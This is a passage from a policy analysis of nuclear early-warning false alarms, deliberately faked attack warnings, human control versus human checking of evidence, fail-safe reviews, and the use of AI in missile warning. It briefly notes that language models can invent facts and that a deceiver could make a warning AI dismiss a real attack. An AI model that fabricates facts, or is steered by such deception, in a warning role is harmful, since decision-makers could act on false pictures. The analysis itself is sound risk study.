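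Petrov's reasoning can also mislead. An attacker who expects the other side to dismiss a small attack could begin with a small one, perhaps against a command centre. Hays thinks Russia may find limited nuclear use increasingly attractive, which would make an attack with only a handful of missiles more plausible than it was in 1983.

One correct decision reveals very little about how often people get this right. Someone who rejected only 5% of false alarms would still have a 5% chance of rejecting the one he happened to face. Adding 1960, 1979 and the faulty chip of 1980 makes four alarms that didn't lead to war. If $p$ is the chance of surviving such an alarm, four successes in a row have the probability $p^4$, which falls to 5% only when

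$$p=0.05^{1/4}\approx0.47$$

Four successes therefore don't rule out a chance of success as low as 50%. They are also a biased sample, because if one alarm had started a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to count the cases.

A deliberate deception would also be much harder to produce than an accidental false alarm. The deceiver would need hundreds of tracks that moved like real missiles, appeared on satellites and radars at the right times, and stayed consistent for perhaps 20 minutes. Geist's view that convincing the United States or Russia of a false attack is still difficult seems reasonable. But a high confidence score doesn't show that a warning is real. The 1960 radar system reported an attack with 99.9% certainty, and Petrov's satellite system reported one at its highest confidence level, because neither system could account for the fault that caused its false alarm.

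### Control of the launch and checking of the evidence

Keating suggests that when people call for a "human in the loop" on nuclear use, they have someone like Petrov in mind. But Petrov had no authority to launch, and his job was to judge the evidence and pass it on. If a president orders a launch because of false information that nobody has questioned, a human has controlled the launch and the deception has still worked. The people Shaw and colleagues interviewed called this "good decisions based on bad information".

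Most official commitments focus on the decision to launch. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he wouldn't call this an agreement, only a sentence that appeared in both governments' accounts of a meeting. The statement isn't binding and doesn't cover the information that leads to the decision.

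The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review went further by committing the country to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar statement that year, though Shanahan points out that the statement doesn't mention AI. The commander of US Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, repeated the commitment to the Senate in March 2025.

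Congress has also stated a policy, in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, that AI should not compromise "nuclear safeguards", which here means protections on US weapons, not IAEA inspections. The passage Hays quotes covers how weapons function, how crews confirm that orders are genuine, and the need for human action to carry out a president's decision.

| Commitment | Human control of the launch | Human checking of the evidence |
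|---|---|---|
| US posture review, 2022 | Yes | Partly, through the word "informing" |
| US-China statement, 2024 | Yes | No |
| Section 1638 (passage quoted by Hays) | Yes | Not for warning data |
| Strategic Command testimony, 2025 | Yes | Partly, in the same words as the posture review |

Even "informing" is vague, because an officer who reads out a computer's alert is in the loop but hasn't checked anything. Kimball complains that governments haven't agreed on definitions or on ways to hold one another to the principle.

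Experts also disagree about whether AI should help produce the warning. Chris McGuire, another former US official, told ChinaTalk that AI has to be present throughout nuclear command systems, except in the decision to use the weapons, and that it would greatly improve early warning. Erin Dumbacher argues in *Foreign Affairs* that people should keep control of early warning until engineers can prevent AI from inventing facts, according to *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?* on the Bulgarian site Dnes.bg. They disagree partly because they have different kinds of AI in mind. Inventing facts is mainly a weakness of language models, and a program that classifies missile tracks has different faults. Under either approach, someone would still need to check the evidence.

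### Fail-safe reviews

A nuclear fail-safe review is a government's thorough examination of its own nuclear weapons systems for weaknesses that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. In the European Leadership Network's *Guarding the unthinkable* (2025), failing safely means that a component can break down without causing such use. For a deceived warning system, this would mean that a false picture does not lead to mistaken nuclear use, even if it reaches the president.

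Congress required an independent US fail-safe review in 2022, and the reviewers finished in 2024, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*. Other countries could conduct their own reviews without negotiations, an advantage that Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* emphasises.

Calls for more fail-safe reviews increased in 2026. On 13 February, 75 senior figures from around the world asked every nuclear-armed state to strengthen its protections, according to the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*. Their statement, published by the European Leadership Network (2026), named AI in attack warning as a danger. It called for protection against a "false warning of an attack" as well as unauthorised launches, and suggested fail-safe reviews as one way to provide it. In July, a declaration issued in Rome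 by Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts also called for reviews, along with meaningful human control and longer decision times, according to the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration*.

In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026), Isabelle Williams argues for reviews specific to AI. She says earlier reviews may have relied on assumptions that AI undermines, such as that systems behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. She also doubts that human control means much if leaders depend on AI assessments or have no time to question them.

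These proposals are broader than the US-China statement because they cover both the decision to launch and the evidence behind it. But the government would still have to fix any problems a review found. Much of the work would be secret, so other countries would have to take the results largely on trust.

To learn how well crews catch deception, the most useful part of a review would be a realistic test. A team could feed a false attack into a separate copy of the warning system, to avoid repeating the 1979 alarm, and record how many crews rejected it, how long they took and which facts they used. The crews would know they were in a simulator, so the results would probably be somewhat optimistic.

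### Whether AI would give people more time

The case for AI in missile warning is that it could find contradictions faster than people can. Agahi suggests it could compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, and look for odd readings that point to a faulty sensor. In 1980 the faulty chip put twos in place of zeros in routine messages that should have reported no missiles. Software that compared those messages with the sensors' reports could have detected the mismatch at once.

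Hays argues that clearer warning data would give leaders more time to confer and let more of them take part. In the earlier example, cutting the analysts' check from five minutes to one would raise the president's time from eight minutes to 12. On the 15-minute flight, it would give the president three minutes instead of none.

Some of this checking doesn't need AI. A table of moonrise times would have explained the 1960 alarm. Learned models should help more with unfamiliar faults, or when there are too many readings for people to compare. A deceiver would also have to keep more details consistent to fool them.

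The minutes saved by faster analysis would not necessarily go to judgement, because commanders could demand faster decisions instead. Hays therefore puts resilience ahead of speed, and cites the US warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a warning of what happens when automation leaves too little time to think. Shaw and colleagues report a related worry that a president might mistake a polished briefing, written by a language model in seconds, for the considered work of experts.

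One way to get the benefit of AI with less risk would be to let it cast doubt on a warning but never confirm one. Separate sensors and the people who run them would still have to confirm the warning. A deceiver could exploit this rule by making the AI flag a real attack as a possible false alarm, so the rule is much better suited to a country whose submarines would survive an attack than to a country with a small arsenal on land.

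Governments can also gain time without new software. Kimball wants nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. The United States deliberately doesn't reveal whether it would launch on warning, after the first explosions or only once an attack was over. If a president had decided to wait for explosions, a false picture on a screen would not be enough to trigger a launch. But a real attack might destroy the missiles in their silos before anyone could fire them, and could kill the president too.
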